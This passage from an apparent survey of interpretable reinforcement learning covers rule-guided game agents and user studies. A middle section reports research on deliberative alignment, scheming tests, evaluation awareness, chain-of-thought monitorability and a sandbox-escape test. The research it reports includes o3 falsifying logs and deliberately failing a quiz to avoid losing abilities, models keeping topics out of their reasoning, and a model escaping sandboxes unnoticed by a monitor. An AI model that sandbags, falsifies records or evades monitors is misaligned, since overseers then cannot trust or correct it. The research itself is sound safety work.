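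The code for a complete NEXUS agent, translated this way, would include the skill networks and would almost certainly be longer than NUDGE's. The published count supports the narrower conclusion that the rules for choosing a skill are short enough for a person to remember.

### Three levels of transparency

Emunds and colleagues acknowledge this limit and describe three levels of decreasing transparency:

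1. The choice of skill is fully traceable to one rule in the symbolic version, and partly traceable in the mixed version.
2. The objective of each skill is readable, because its reward function is explicit.
3. The choice of actions within a skill remains neural.

They claim to explain why the agent selects a skill and what that skill is trained to achieve, but not how the agent carries it out. They leave a user study for future work.

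At the second level, a reader has to look at the skill's reward function as well as its name. The "fight enemies" skill is rewarded whenever the score rises, including when the submarine delivers divers, so the network may have learned more than fighting.

### Scores and the goals in the manual

Emunds and colleagues trained all their agents on lists of objects, with six random seeds. Besides the game score, they measured progress towards the goal stated in the manual. In Seaquest, this was the number of divers collected. In Kangaroo, it was the share of the level's floors reached on the way to the joey. Values above 100% presumably include floors of the next level.

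| Agent | Seaquest: score | Seaquest: divers | Kangaroo: score | Kangaroo: floors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 915 | 6.7 | 550 | 33% |
| PQN | 1,361 | 4.8 | 950 | 47% |
| NEXUS, neural | 2,101 | 9.2 | 1,889 | 71% |
| NEXUS, symbolic | 2,229 | 12.4 | 1,030 | 84% |
| NEXUS, mixed | 2,186 | 10.8 | 909 | 86% |
| NUDGE | 47 | 4.1 | 1,522 | 110% |
| BlendRL | 2,139 | 15.8 | 1,956 | 102% |

All three NEXUS versions did better than PPO and PQN on the manual's goals. In Kangaroo, the symbolic and mixed versions scored about the same as PQN but climbed much higher. Emunds and colleagues conclude that NEXUS is less prone to reward hacking.

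Much of this advantage comes from the skill rewards rather than the rules, since the neural version also beat PPO and PQN without rules. The skill rewards are close to what the researchers measured. One skill in Kangaroo is rewarded for moving up, and one in Seaquest for collecting divers, while PPO and PQN were rewarded only with the game's points.

The effect of the rules is clearer in simplified games. Emunds and colleagues removed all the threats and tested the agents without further training.

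| Agent | Seaquest: score | Seaquest: divers | Kangaroo: score | Kangaroo: floors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 | 4.7 | 150 | 33% |
| PQN | 0 | 4.0 | 339 | 41% |
| NEXUS, neural | 0 | 6.7 | 551 | 59% |
| NEXUS, symbolic | 9,417 | 41.0 | 449 | 52% |
| NEXUS, mixed | 2,483 | 15.3 | 675 | 72% |
| NUDGE | 113 | 7.3 | 1,967 | 102% |
| BlendRL | 24,756 | 55.6 | 1,944 | 118% |

In Seaquest without enemies, the symbolic version scored 9,417 and the neural version scored 0. The rules kept sending the submarine to the divers and then to the surface, while the neural version had learned to choose skills in a game with enemies. The neural version collected 6.7 divers on average despite scoring 0, so the diver count evidently includes divers who never reached the surface. In Kangaroo, the symbolic version did no better than the neural one.

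NUDGE and BlendRL climbed higher in Kangaroo than any version of NEXUS, whether or not the game included threats. BlendRL also collected the most divers in Seaquest, but its results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 43 divers in the simplified game. Emunds and colleagues attribute both systems' performance in the simplified games to the detailed knowledge that people coded into them, such as exactly when to fire. They present NEXUS as a way to save that labour and accept a trade-off with performance.

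The third game was Crafter, a survival game in which the agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. NEXUS learned all five skills that GPT-4o had proposed, while PQN concentrated on some of them. When the researchers removed the need to drink, all three NEXUS versions did as well as before or better. The paper presents these results only as curves.

### Noisy detections

NEXUS received object positions directly from the games. To imitate an unreliable detector, Emunds and colleagues treated each object as undetected 10% of the time and used its last known position. They also added random errors to each object's attributes, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels for positions.

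When the noise was added only after training, all the agents performed much worse in Seaquest, though the symbolic and mixed versions still rescued relatively many divers. The NEXUS versions lost little performance when the noise was also present during training. In Kangaroo, adding noise only after training unexpectedly improved every agent's performance. Emunds and colleagues suggest that noise made the agents explore more and prevented them from learning misleading patterns. This could explain the results of agents trained with noise, but not the improvement in agents exposed to it only after training.

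### What people changed in the drafts

Emunds and colleagues kept most of GPT-4o's skills and the general structure of its rules, but they made many corrections. Some only adapted the code to their software, while others changed what the agent does:

- GPT-4o's first rule for Seaquest was to avoid any nearby threat. With low oxygen and a threatening enemy, the submarine would have dodged instead of surfacing. The researchers removed the avoidance skill and changed the order of the rules.
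- The draft calculated the number of divers on board as six minus the number with a valid position, which would apparently make an empty screen count as a full submarine. The final reward for rescuing divers uses the game's own counter.
- In Kangaroo, the draft treated a monkey as dangerous only within a distance of 1. The final thresholds are 35 and 50 pixels.
- In Crafter, the draft put eating, drinking and sleeping before combat. The researchers reversed the order and wrote all the skill rewards themselves.

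The researchers also wrote the rules for the mixed version by hand, based on the symbolic ones. The published rules are therefore the work of both GPT-4o and the researchers, and the good results don't show how well GPT-4o's unedited drafts would have performed. The drafts for the two Atari games date from July 2025, and newer models may need fewer corrections.

In BlendRL, the language model contributed even less of the strategy. People wrote instructions in English, such as telling the submarine to go up once it is full of divers, and GPT-4o translated them into logical rules. Given five good example translations, GPT-4o produced the intended rules in all ten attempts for each of three games. With one poor example, it succeeded in only one of ten attempts for Seaquest, and without examples it never succeeded in any game. Many of the failed attempts had the wrong format.

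### Correcting the rules from experience

*SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's experience to correct a language model's mistakes. The model reads a game's manual and proposes skills with preconditions and effects. To make an iron pickaxe, for example, the agent needs a table, a furnace, a stone pickaxe, wood, coal and iron. A symbolic planner puts the skills in order, and PPO trains a network for each. After the first successful attempts at a skill, the language model checks its description of the skill against a record of what happened and revises the description. If the agent fails to learn a skill, the model uses the failed attempts to revise the description.

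In one test, the agent had to find a diamond in a version of Crafter. The language model first estimated that the agent needed 19 units of wood, 11 of stone and 3 of iron, when 9, 5 and 1 were enough. With corrections, the agent found a diamond in 88.2% of games, compared with 67.3% without them and 46.9% for the best conventional method. Zabounidis and colleagues then changed the recipe so that an iron pickaxe required two units of iron instead of one. Success fell to 5.4% with the old description and recovered to 86.1% after the model revised it.

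The corrections can also reveal requirements that the manual omits. To eat a plant, the agent has to survive for about 600 steps while the plant ripens. Agents with corrections succeeded in over 90% of games, while agents without them never did. Emunds and colleagues suggest that a similar analysis could check the code that language models write for NEXUS.

SCALAR trains only the skills that the agent needs for its target. An agent can reach the dungeon in the full version of the game without fighting, so the analysis never identified combat as a prerequisite. SCALAR's agent reached the dungeon in 58.4% of games, compared with 96.5% for the best conventional method, whose agent also earned rewards for fighting. SCALAR also carries out its skills in a fixed order, so unlike NEXUS, it cannot switch to another skill when an opportunity arises.

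## Written rules in the training of language models

Language models can write rules for another agent, as in NEXUS, but developers also train language models to follow written rules. These rules are ordinary prose, such as a company's guidelines on which requests to refuse. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the conversation so far, the actions are the words the model writes, and the reward is often a second model's score for the answer.

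Many recent models write a chain of thought, a working text that precedes the answer. It is hard to establish that a rule cited in this text is the reason for the model's action, even when the model does what the rule requires and the rule appears to be the reason.

### How deliberative alignment works

OpenAI used a method called deliberative alignment to train its o-series of reasoning models. The rules come from a safety specification, a text written by people. (OpenAI also calls such texts policies, in the everyday sense of an organisation's rules.) According to OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), a summary of a paper by Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, earlier methods used the specification only to label example answers. The model never received the rules and had to infer them from the examples. Deliberative alignment teaches the text directly:

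1. Developers first train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any data about safety.
2. They give it a request together with the relevant part of the specification. The model writes a chain of thought that refers to the rules, followed by an answer.
3. A judge model that can see the specification scores these responses, and a filter removes the poor ones.
4. The developers delete the specification from the prompts and train the model to reproduce the remaining chains of thought and answers. Since the rules are no longer in front of it, the model has to learn to recall them.
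5. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the model answers further requests, and the judge, still with access to the specification, supplies the reward.

Nobody has to write or label example answers, but people still write the specification and sort the requests into safety categories.

OpenAI illustrates the result with a request written in ROT13, a code that shifts every letter by 13 places. The user asks how to take payments for a porn site so that the police cannot trace them. The chain of thought of the model, o1, includes the decoded message, the rule that it must not help people break the law, and the inference that the user is probably trying to trick it. The model then refuses.

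In OpenAI's tests, o1 was better than GPT-4o at refusing malicious requests and at answering harmless ones that sound suspicious. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the written rules, because o1 also reasons before it answers and GPT-4o does not.

### Rules without a rule module

A model trained by deliberative alignment has no separate component that applies the rules after training, whereas a shield checks every action against its specification and can block it. The model's weights make it likely to recall a rule and follow it, but nothing else intervenes if it fails to do either. If engineers edit the specification, the change has no effect until they retrain the model.

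The ProLoNet is the closest parallel among the earlier systems, since it also turns a person's rules into weights that later training can change. A ProLoNet starts as a direct translation of the expert's tree, whereas a language model learns its rules from examples and may learn them incompletely. However, the language model can restate a rule in plain English each time it makes a decision, which a ProLoNet cannot do.

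Developers could instead include the whole specification in every prompt. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) point out that this lengthens prompts and slows responses, and that the model may still overlook the relevant instruction.

Pathmanathan and Huang also tested how thoroughly the training works. They had seven reasoning models write chains of thought based on a specification, then trained six smaller models on the results. The smaller models learned to reason about safety but still gave some harmful answers, often after a chain of thought that looked like proper deliberation. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each harmful request, they found many cases in which a model's first answer was unsafe but most of its answers were safe, so the models had learned to follow the rules most of the time, but not reliably.

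Pathmanathan and Huang compared the trained student's internal state at the last word of each answer with that of the same model before training. The two states were more alike for unsafe answers than for safe ones, which suggests that the unsafe answers came from habits the training had not displaced. The researchers then had the program pick whichever of eight answers showed the greatest difference between the two states. On three sets of harmful requests, this reduced the rate of successful attacks by an average of 28.2%, 31.3% and 35.4%, while picking at random made almost no difference. Choosing answers by their difference in state also lowered scores on mathematics by 7.6% and on general knowledge by 11.4%.

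All the students were small models, with at most 14 billion weights, trained to imitate other models' reasoning. In OpenAI's version, the model learns from chains of thought it wrote itself, so its old habits may be less of a problem.

### Scheming and the awareness of being tested

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) applied the method to scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Tests for scheming put an agent in a situation where it would benefit from deception. In one, the agent records measurements that exceed a permitted limit and is under pressure to falsify the log.

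Good behaviour in such a test is hard to interpret if the agent recognises the test. OpenAI's model o3 occasionally wrote remarks like "This looks like a test of alignment", and Schoen and colleagues found that this awareness influenced how often it misbehaved. In the follow-up *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) looked for the origin of this awareness in o3's ordinary training rather than in the anti-scheming experiment. The share of test runs in which the model mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% during reinforcement learning on general capabilities, before any safety training and even though nobody had trained the model on such tests.

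Schoen and Nitishinskaya use "metagaming" for the broader habit of reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the agent. They measured it late in the capabilities training and again in the released o3, which had also gone through alignment training.

| Test | Runs with metagaming | Runs with misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Deliberately failing a quiz | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
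| Claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | not reported |

In the quiz, the agent learns that a high score will have an unwelcome consequence, such as losing some of its abilities. Both figures rose here, and o3's chain of thought suggests that it failed on purpose at least partly to avoid that consequence.

Falsification almost disappeared in the log test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya offer two explanations but cannot yet tell which is right. The model may have learned to keep honest records for the right reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing down its thoughts about the grader.

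The second possibility arises because a judge that rewards compliance with a specification nearly always rewards what the rules require. A model can therefore earn full marks by learning either to follow the rules or to predict what the judge will reward, much as the Pong agents could play well by tracking the opponent instead of the ball. The difference matters only when the model predicts that nobody is checking its answers.

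A chain of thought that never mentions a test is weak evidence that the model is unaware of one. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) studied a model organism, a model trained to show a problem that researchers want to examine. The model organism mentioned being tested in 0–1% of runs on an outside benchmark, compared with 6–23% for the original model and a control. The paper calls awareness of testing a "standing confounder" for evaluations of scheming.

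### Does the cited rule cause the action?

Deliberative alignment gives a special reason for doubt because the fourth step above trains the model to imitate texts that mention the specification. The model might therefore settle on a refusal first and then cite the specification only because it was trained to.

The best evidence against this suspicion comes from *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025), which gave four open models 1,946 harmful or borderline requests. For each request, a model wrote five chains of thought and five answers from each chain. An automatic grader scored the answers from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance.

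If the chain of thought made no difference, answers that share a chain should vary as much as answers from different chains. Suppose a model writes two chains, and every answer that follows the first chain scores 0 while every answer that follows the second scores 1. The standard deviation of the scores is 0.5 across all the answers but 0 within each chain, so the chain accounts for all the variation.

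Fixing the chain of thought reduced the variation in all four models. It almost eliminated the variation in GPT-OSS-20B, the only one of the four trained by deliberative alignment, where the average standard deviation within a chain was 0.003. That model refuses most such requests anyway, so its answers varied little to begin with. But for some requests, some of its chains always led to a refusal and others always led to compliance.

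This shows that the answer depends on the chain of thought, but not that it depends on the rule. Many chains end with a verdict such as "must refuse", and the answer could follow that verdict whether or not the verdict came from the rule.

In a second experiment, Yamaguchi and colleagues cut the reasoning chains off after each sentence and had the model continue ten times from each cut, which shows when the outcome becomes fixed. They used only requests where the chain clearly decided the outcome. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome took shape gradually, as one would expect if the model were weighing up the request. In a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, it was often fixed after one sentence. For a request about identity theft, a chain that began with the model "trying to figure out" how someone might do it led to compliance, with an average score of 0.98. A chain that began with "someone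 is asking me" how to do it led to refusal every time. Neither opening mentions a rule, so any rule the model cited later in those chains came too late to affect the outcome.

The same openings had similar effects on another model with the same teacher. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that imitation may produce reasoning with "the form of deliberation without its full function". They caution that the two models in this experiment differ in size, so the training method may not be the only cause.

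Other tests suggest that a model's reasoning partly influences its decisions. *Why2Speak* (2026) examines models that must decide whether to intervene or hold back. Cutting their reasoning short changed many decisions, but much of this effect came from disrupting the usual format, regardless of what the text said. Keeping the first half of the original reasoning moved the decisions back towards the original ones, a modest but statistically reliable effect. The paper describes the reasoning as "neither fully causal nor simply decorative". *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews earlier tests and reports similarly mixed results. One study found reasoning models much more faithful than other models, though only when the prompt contained a planted hint. Another found that unfaithful reasoning is common in natural settings.

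### Testing a citation by changing the request

Anyone with access to the model can also test whether a rule it cites explains its behaviour. If o1 refused the question about payments because the user wanted to hide from the police, it should answer the same question when that wish is removed from the prompt. If it still refuses, the stated reason was at best incomplete.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) automated this kind of test for language models in general. Its program, CHIVE, looks for unexpected behaviour, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and samples new responses to see which edits change the behaviour. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the output of a short function, randomNum(max, min), in 26 of 30 responses. After CHIVE renamed the parameters to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30, so the misleading names had caused it.

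Karvonen and colleagues ran CHIVE on reasoning models and found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict even from the chain of thought, including cases where the chain was unfaithful. This is the strongest evidence here against taking a citation at face value, because the behaviours arose in realistic prompts and not from planted hints. But CHIVE selects for unexpected behaviour, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary refusal has a different cause from the stated one.

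In the same experiments, Karvonen and colleagues also tested three tools that interpret a model's internal activations. None helped an AI system predict the effect of an edit better than the transcript alone did, which is a reason to keep reading transcripts. A full investigation costs about one or two dollars, so a developer could afford to check a sample of the refusals that cite a particular rule.

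### Will the reasoning stay readable?

A safety monitor needs only a warning of a harmful action, not a complete explanation of it, and a model gives that warning when it plans the action in plain English. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) therefore argue for monitoring chains of thought alongside other safety methods. They accept that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and warn that the opportunity may be fragile.

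The warning is reliable only if the model has to write its reasoning down and cannot easily control what it writes. The second condition seemed to hold in March 2026, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that the leading models had little of this control.

By the end of the year, both conditions looked weaker. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests leading models before their release. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026),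 gives the main figures:

- Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about 6 minutes.
- Recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, but they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only with explicit instructions, so it's unclear how often models do it in normal use.

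OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the first trend to better pretraining and some architectural changes, and the second to reinforcement learning and training on text from other models. It calls both measures imperfect proxies but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

These results matter more for cited rules than for long plans. Deciding whether a request breaks a rule usually takes much less work than a 40-minute mathematics problem, so a recent model could probably do so without writing anything. The citation in its chain of thought may then be accurate, but the model did not need to write it to reach the decision. A plan with many steps is harder to carry out without writing it down, so a monitor has a better chance of finding it in the text.

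Monitoring only a model's actions is not a safe substitute for reading its reasoning. In another of the institute's tests, models tried to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a program can do, while a monitor checked their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

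## How much of the behaviour the knowledge explains

A language model may cite a rule that was not the reason for its answer. Similarly, the readable knowledge in a game-playing agent may not be the reason for its actions, because most of these agents combine that knowledge with networks that people cannot interpret. The table compares the eight main systems.

| System | Who supplied the knowledge | Where it acts | Readable after training | Not readable | Has anyone measured interpretability? |
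|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-interposing learning | Researchers | Replaces conflicting actions | Safety rules, which stay active | The network's choice among permitted actions | No |
| KoGuN | Researchers | Adds to the preference for each action | The rules and their weights | The refine module, which dominates by the end | No |
| ProLoNets | An expert or study participants | Sets the starting weights | Little, unless someone converts the soft tree | Weighted sums in the trained nodes | Only in a related study of converted trees, with 15 people |
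| SDRL | An expert | Chooses the subtasks | Causal laws, plan, success rates | The networks that carry out the subtasks | No |
| SR-DQN | Earlier learning systems, using people's predicates | Guides exploration and rescales Q-values | The rules | The Q-network and how far it agrees with the rules | No |
| SCoBots | Researchers, who chose the concepts | Supplies the policy's inputs | The concepts and a distilled tree | The network, wherever the tree departs from it | Not with a score, but reading the tree exposed a flaw |
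| NEXUS | GPT-4o and researchers | Chooses or limits the skill | Rules for choosing skills, skill rewards | The skill networks and, in the mixed version, the Q-function | Its designers counted the conditions a reader must check |
| Deliberative alignment | People at OpenAI | Shapes training examples and rewards | The specification and the chain of thought | Whether a cited rule caused the answer | Others tested whether answers depend on the chain of thought |

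For most of these systems, nobody tested whether people understood the finished agent. Researchers who called an agent interpretable usually did so because of the form of its knowledge.

### The objection and its premises

The objection that interpretability reaches only as far as the supplied knowledge has two premises:

- People can read only the explicit knowledge in such an agent.
- The agent's behaviour also depends on parts it has learned.

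If both are true, an explanation based on the knowledge stops where the knowledge stops.

Much of the behaviour clearly depends on learned parts. Once an acceleration rule has faded, a DQN makes every choice, and in SDRL, networks carry out every step of the plan. Saulières nevertheless lists SDRL among "inherently understandable" policies, meaning that looking at the policy should explain each decision. SDRL meets that standard when it chooses a subtask, but not when the character jumps over the skull. Of the 54 works in the category, 20 are hierarchical like SDRL, so fewer than 54 may be readable throughout. Some agents, however, act on rules alone. In DERRL, which supplied SR-DQN's rules for DoorKey, the learned rules are the whole policy.

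The claim that people can read only the explicit knowledge is less certain. Nobody told the SCoBot to follow its opponent in Pong, yet the researchers found this behaviour in its decision tree, and DERRL's readable rules came from training too. Supplied knowledge can also become unreadable. Training can turn a ProLoNet's simple questions into weighted sums, and GRAIL's "left of flag" kept its name while its meaning changed.

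How much the knowledge explains also depends on the agent's inputs. Glanois and colleagues argue that a fully interpretable agent needs intelligible inputs and an intelligible model of its task, as well as a readable way of making decisions. Yu and colleagues note that many methods for learning a task's stages assume that detectors never make mistakes. Rules learned this way explain the behaviour only if the symbols are grounded correctly.

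The objection still holds after these corrections, but in a narrower form. An explanation stops where the readable part of the agent no longer determines the agent's actions. This can happen when no rule applies or when a rule applies but leaves several actions open.

### Coverage and decisiveness

Coverage is the share of an agent's decisions in which at least one rule applies, and decisiveness is the share in which the rules alone determine the action. Papers often report neither, although a log of the trained agent's decisions is enough to calculate both.

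Take an invented agent with four possible actions and a log of 1,000 decisions. At least one rule applies in 600 of them, so coverage is 60%. In 150 of those, the rules leave only one action, so decisiveness is 15%. In the other 450, suppose that they exclude one action and leave three. Someone who knows the rules but not the network can only guess among the remaining actions:

| Situation | Decisions | Actions left | Expected correct guesses |
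|---|---|---|---|
| The rules settle the action | 150 | 1 | 150 |
| The rules exclude one action | 450 | 3 | 150 |
| No rule applies | 400 | 4 | 100 |

Someone who knew the rules would correctly predict 400 of the 1,000 actions, or 40%, compared with 25% for someone who did not. This improvement of 15 percentage points is much smaller than the rules' 60% coverage might suggest.

The difference between the two numbers is largest for safety rules. A rule against stepping into a neighbouring trap covers the decision but does not settle it, because it excludes only one move out of four. In KoGuN, the network can normally outweigh the rules by the end of training, so the rules settle almost no decisions. Fidelity is a better measure for such mixtures of rules and network.

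Both numbers also depend on what counts as a decision. In the symbolic version of NEXUS, the rules determine every choice of skill but no individual action. Reporting only that the rules are "100% decisive" would be misleading unless the paper specified that the figure refers to choices of skill.

Neither number measures how much a decision matters. A rule for avoiding traps might apply in 2% of moves and still fully explain why the agent never falls into one. Researchers could therefore report coverage separately for dangerous situations.

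### When a plan is enough

One reply to the objection is that many people do not need an explanation of every action. Glanois and colleagues point out that end users, engineers and legislators may need different explanations. Someone supervising the agent in Montezuma's Revenge may only want to know that it is fetching the key. An engineer who wants to know why it keeps hitting the skull needs to understand the network that controls the jump.

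The experiment in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) supports the idea that goals need their own explanation. The researchers trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life quickly. They showed 100 people game situations with an explanation of the agent's behaviour and asked which goal the agent was pursuing. None of the explanations consisted of rules or trees.

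| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the agent's next 40 rewards | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% |
| Image highlighting what influenced the next action | 22.5% |
| Guessing | 25% |

People who knew the agent's next action, or what had influenced it, did about as well as if they had guessed. SDRL and NEXUS have the advantage of stating the goal of each subtask or skill directly, but a network may have learned more than that goal, as with the "fight enemies" skill in NEXUS.

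### Named inputs and unnamed ones

Another reply is that a readable vocabulary can reveal behaviour nobody put in, as it did in Pong. This depends on the tree's inputs having names as much as on the tree itself. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) fits simple models, including decision trees, to the decisions of agents trained on two Atari games. The inputs to these trees are 16 unnamed numbers that a neural network computes from the screen. In one example from Ms. Pac-Man, the tree chooses action 7 because feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08.

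Qian and colleagues used a language model to explain this decision in plain English. The explanation was that the agent chose action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold and the other two features were below theirs. The tree may be simple, but it is not decomposable, because its features have no clear meanings. A shortcut like the one in Pong could go unnoticed in it. Qian and colleagues acknowledge the problem and plan to look for features with meanings.

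The trees for Lunar Lander are different because that game supplies quantities such as height, angle and vertical speed. Vertical speed had the most influence on each of the three trained agents. A reader can compare this with what a safe landing requires.

### Making the whole policy readable

If a tree or program replaces the network completely, the objection's second premise no longer holds, but the replacement may no longer do the task.

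In Lunar Lander, Qian and colleagues fitted a tree that chose the same action as a DQN agent in 78% of situations but earned only 45.6% of the agent's reward. A logistic regression, which calculates a weighted score for each action, matched the agent in 73% of situations but earned 198.4% of its reward. A few mistakes at critical moments can cause a crash, so high agreement does not guarantee good performance.

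Part of the reason may be that Qian and colleagues trained the copy only on situations the original agent had reached. A copy that makes a mistake can end up in situations missing from its training data. An alternative called DAgger lets the copy act and records what the original would have done in the situations the copy reaches. Kohler and colleagues found that this gave better copies than training on situations the original had reached.

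The trees in *ReShap* did much better in the Atari games, where those copied from DQN and PPO agents kept almost all of the reward. However, these results come from the full trees, which the reader doesn't see. The printed trees stop after three questions to keep them legible.

Kohler and colleagues copied trained networks into about 40,000 small models, including trees, linear formulas and networks with as few as two units per layer. Some relatively simple copies did well in Pong, which has 20 input numbers, but none reached the required score in Seaquest, which has 180. The best compromise between simplicity and reward was a tree in Pong and a small network in Lunar Lander. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents *INTERPRETER*, a method that also copies trained agents into tree programs. The paper reports that these programs match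 the original agents and that people can edit them, though the tests in the trees combine several inputs.

Researchers can also train a readable policy from the start. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) does this with decision trees that test one yes-or-no condition at a time during training. Each leaf contains a short formula, such as setting the main engine to 2.1 times the lander's angle plus 0.2. In Lunar Lander, where a score above 200 counts as a success, trees with one quantity per formula scored 190.1, those with two scored 258.4, and those with all eight scored 300.5. A designer can therefore give up some readability for better performance.

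In a simulated section of the I-94 motorway, a tree with 49 parameters scored 910.93 and a network with 71,426 parameters scored 897.13. But a network with 46 parameters scored 907.11, so this task evidently did not need a large network. The result is encouraging for tasks with a few well-chosen inputs, but less relevant to an agent that has to learn from the screen.

### Do people predict agents better?

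Yu and colleagues repeat the common expectation that policies made of explicit symbols are easier to understand. Several experiments have tested this, but most used complete trees rather than partial rules like those in rule-interposing learning or KoGuN.

*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* reports a study in which 34 people used three models of a simulated driver: a tree, a paragraph of rules taken from a tree, and a neural network. For each model, they worked out by hand how the car would accelerate and change lanes in three situations. They were significantly more accurate with the tree than with the network (p < 0.05), and significantly faster with either the tree or the paragraph than with the network (p < 0.001). The tree and the paragraph did not differ significantly, and adding a picture of the traffic did not help much. Participants only had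 to follow a calculation, so the task did not test whether they knew why the driver behaved as it did.

*Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) reports a larger online experiment in which 231 people predicted from video clips what a car on a motorway would do next. They first answered four questions without help, then four with an explanation in one of four formats: a tree, a text, a simplified text or a computer program. People with the tree answered about one more question correctly, out of four, than people with either text, but participants rated the simplified text as significantly more useful than the tree. Those with little experience of computing also predicted better with the simplified text, so the best format depends on the reader.

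Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, showed 48 people recordings of a person and a computer-controlled helper in the building game Minecraft, stopping every two minutes to test their understanding. Viewers saw the helper's decision trees, a short phrase about what it was doing, or no explanation. Both kinds of explanation improved their understanding of how the helper made decisions, but only the trees significantly improved their predictions of what it would do. The researchers designed the trees by hand, with four leaves each, so the result may not apply to larger trees that an agent has learned.

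Qian and colleagues also had 50 people trace their Ms. Pac-Man tree, whose features are unnamed. The study could have shown whether people can follow a tree whose terms mean nothing to them, but the paper gives the results only as charts. The test questions list values for features 2, 4 and 12, while the printed tree begins with feature 13, so participants either saw a different tree or lacked a number they needed.

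### Do people work better with readable agents?

Better predictions did not always lead to better teamwork. In a second Minecraft experiment by Paleja and colleagues, 30 people built a house with the helper. The 13 slower players finished sooner with the short phrases, but not with the decision trees. The 17 faster players took longer with explanations than without. Paleja and colleagues suggest that reading the explanations took more attention than the information was worth. The results support the argument that a brief account of the current task can be more useful than a full policy.

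*Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) also tested whether people can correct an agent. In five groups of ten, participants played the cooking game Overcooked with a computer partner, for four rounds in each of two kitchens. One group saw the partner's decision tree between rounds, and another had the same partner but did not see the tree. Seeing the tree brought no measurable benefit. After simplification, the trees had only two or three leaves, so players may have worked out the partner's behaviour by watching it.

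Being able to read the tree was useful mainly because it allowed people to change it. A third group could edit the tree, and in the kitchen where cooperation was optional, these players scored significantly higher than those who could only look at it. In the other kitchen, where players had to pass each other ingredients, editing made no significant difference.

A group whose partner was an opaque neural network generally scored highest. This network had also outperformed the trees in simulations before the experiment, scoring 403 and 295 in the two kitchens, compared with 315 and 171 for the trees. The comparison therefore reflects the difficulty of training good trees as well as any effect of readability.

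Team scores alone are weak evidence of understanding. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that a tree-based partner achieved the highest average scores with people in all five Overcooked kitchens tested. It was compared with two reduced versions of the same method, so the result supports the tree's ability to predict its partner's behaviour but does not show that players benefited from being able to read the tree.

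### Ratings and correct answers

Many studies ask people how well they understood an agent, which is easier than testing their understanding. In the Ms. Pac-Man experiment, Towers and colleagues found no correlation between how well participants thought they understood and how accurate they were, and participants were often overconfident. This weakens the evidence from the study by Silva and colleagues, in which converted trees received favourable ratings.

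A person can predict an agent's decisions accurately without knowing its rule. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), a study outside reinforcement learning, examined 23 people who had predicted at least 80% of an AI system's decisions correctly. Twelve could state the system's rule, nine described a different rule, and two said they had found no pattern. People who predict well without knowing the rule may predict wrongly when the situation changes, and would not know which rule to edit.

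### Measures without users

Kohler and colleagues measure interpretability by the computing time and file size of translated policies, because user studies are expensive and their results depend on the participants and the task. They criticise papers that call a policy interpretable because it is a tree, without measuring anything, and papers that only count a tree's nodes.

The results depended on the choice of measure. Trees were easier to follow than networks when measured by computing time, but when file size was the measure, a network could be easier to read than a tree with a similar number of parameters. A balanced tree with 128 leaves contains 127 questions but uses only seven of them for a single decision, while a small network uses nearly all its weights every time.

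Kohler and colleagues checked their measures against earlier user studies, in which people found trees easier to understand than equations. Ranking by computing time gave the same order. For networks, both measures were also related to how long a program needs to prove that the policy never takes a particular action in a given range of situations.

Neither measure accounts for what the inputs mean. In the translated code, every input is just a numbered entry in a list. Two trees of the same shape would get nearly the same score, even if one tested vertical speed and the other tested "feature 13".

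## Whether the designer must already know the solution

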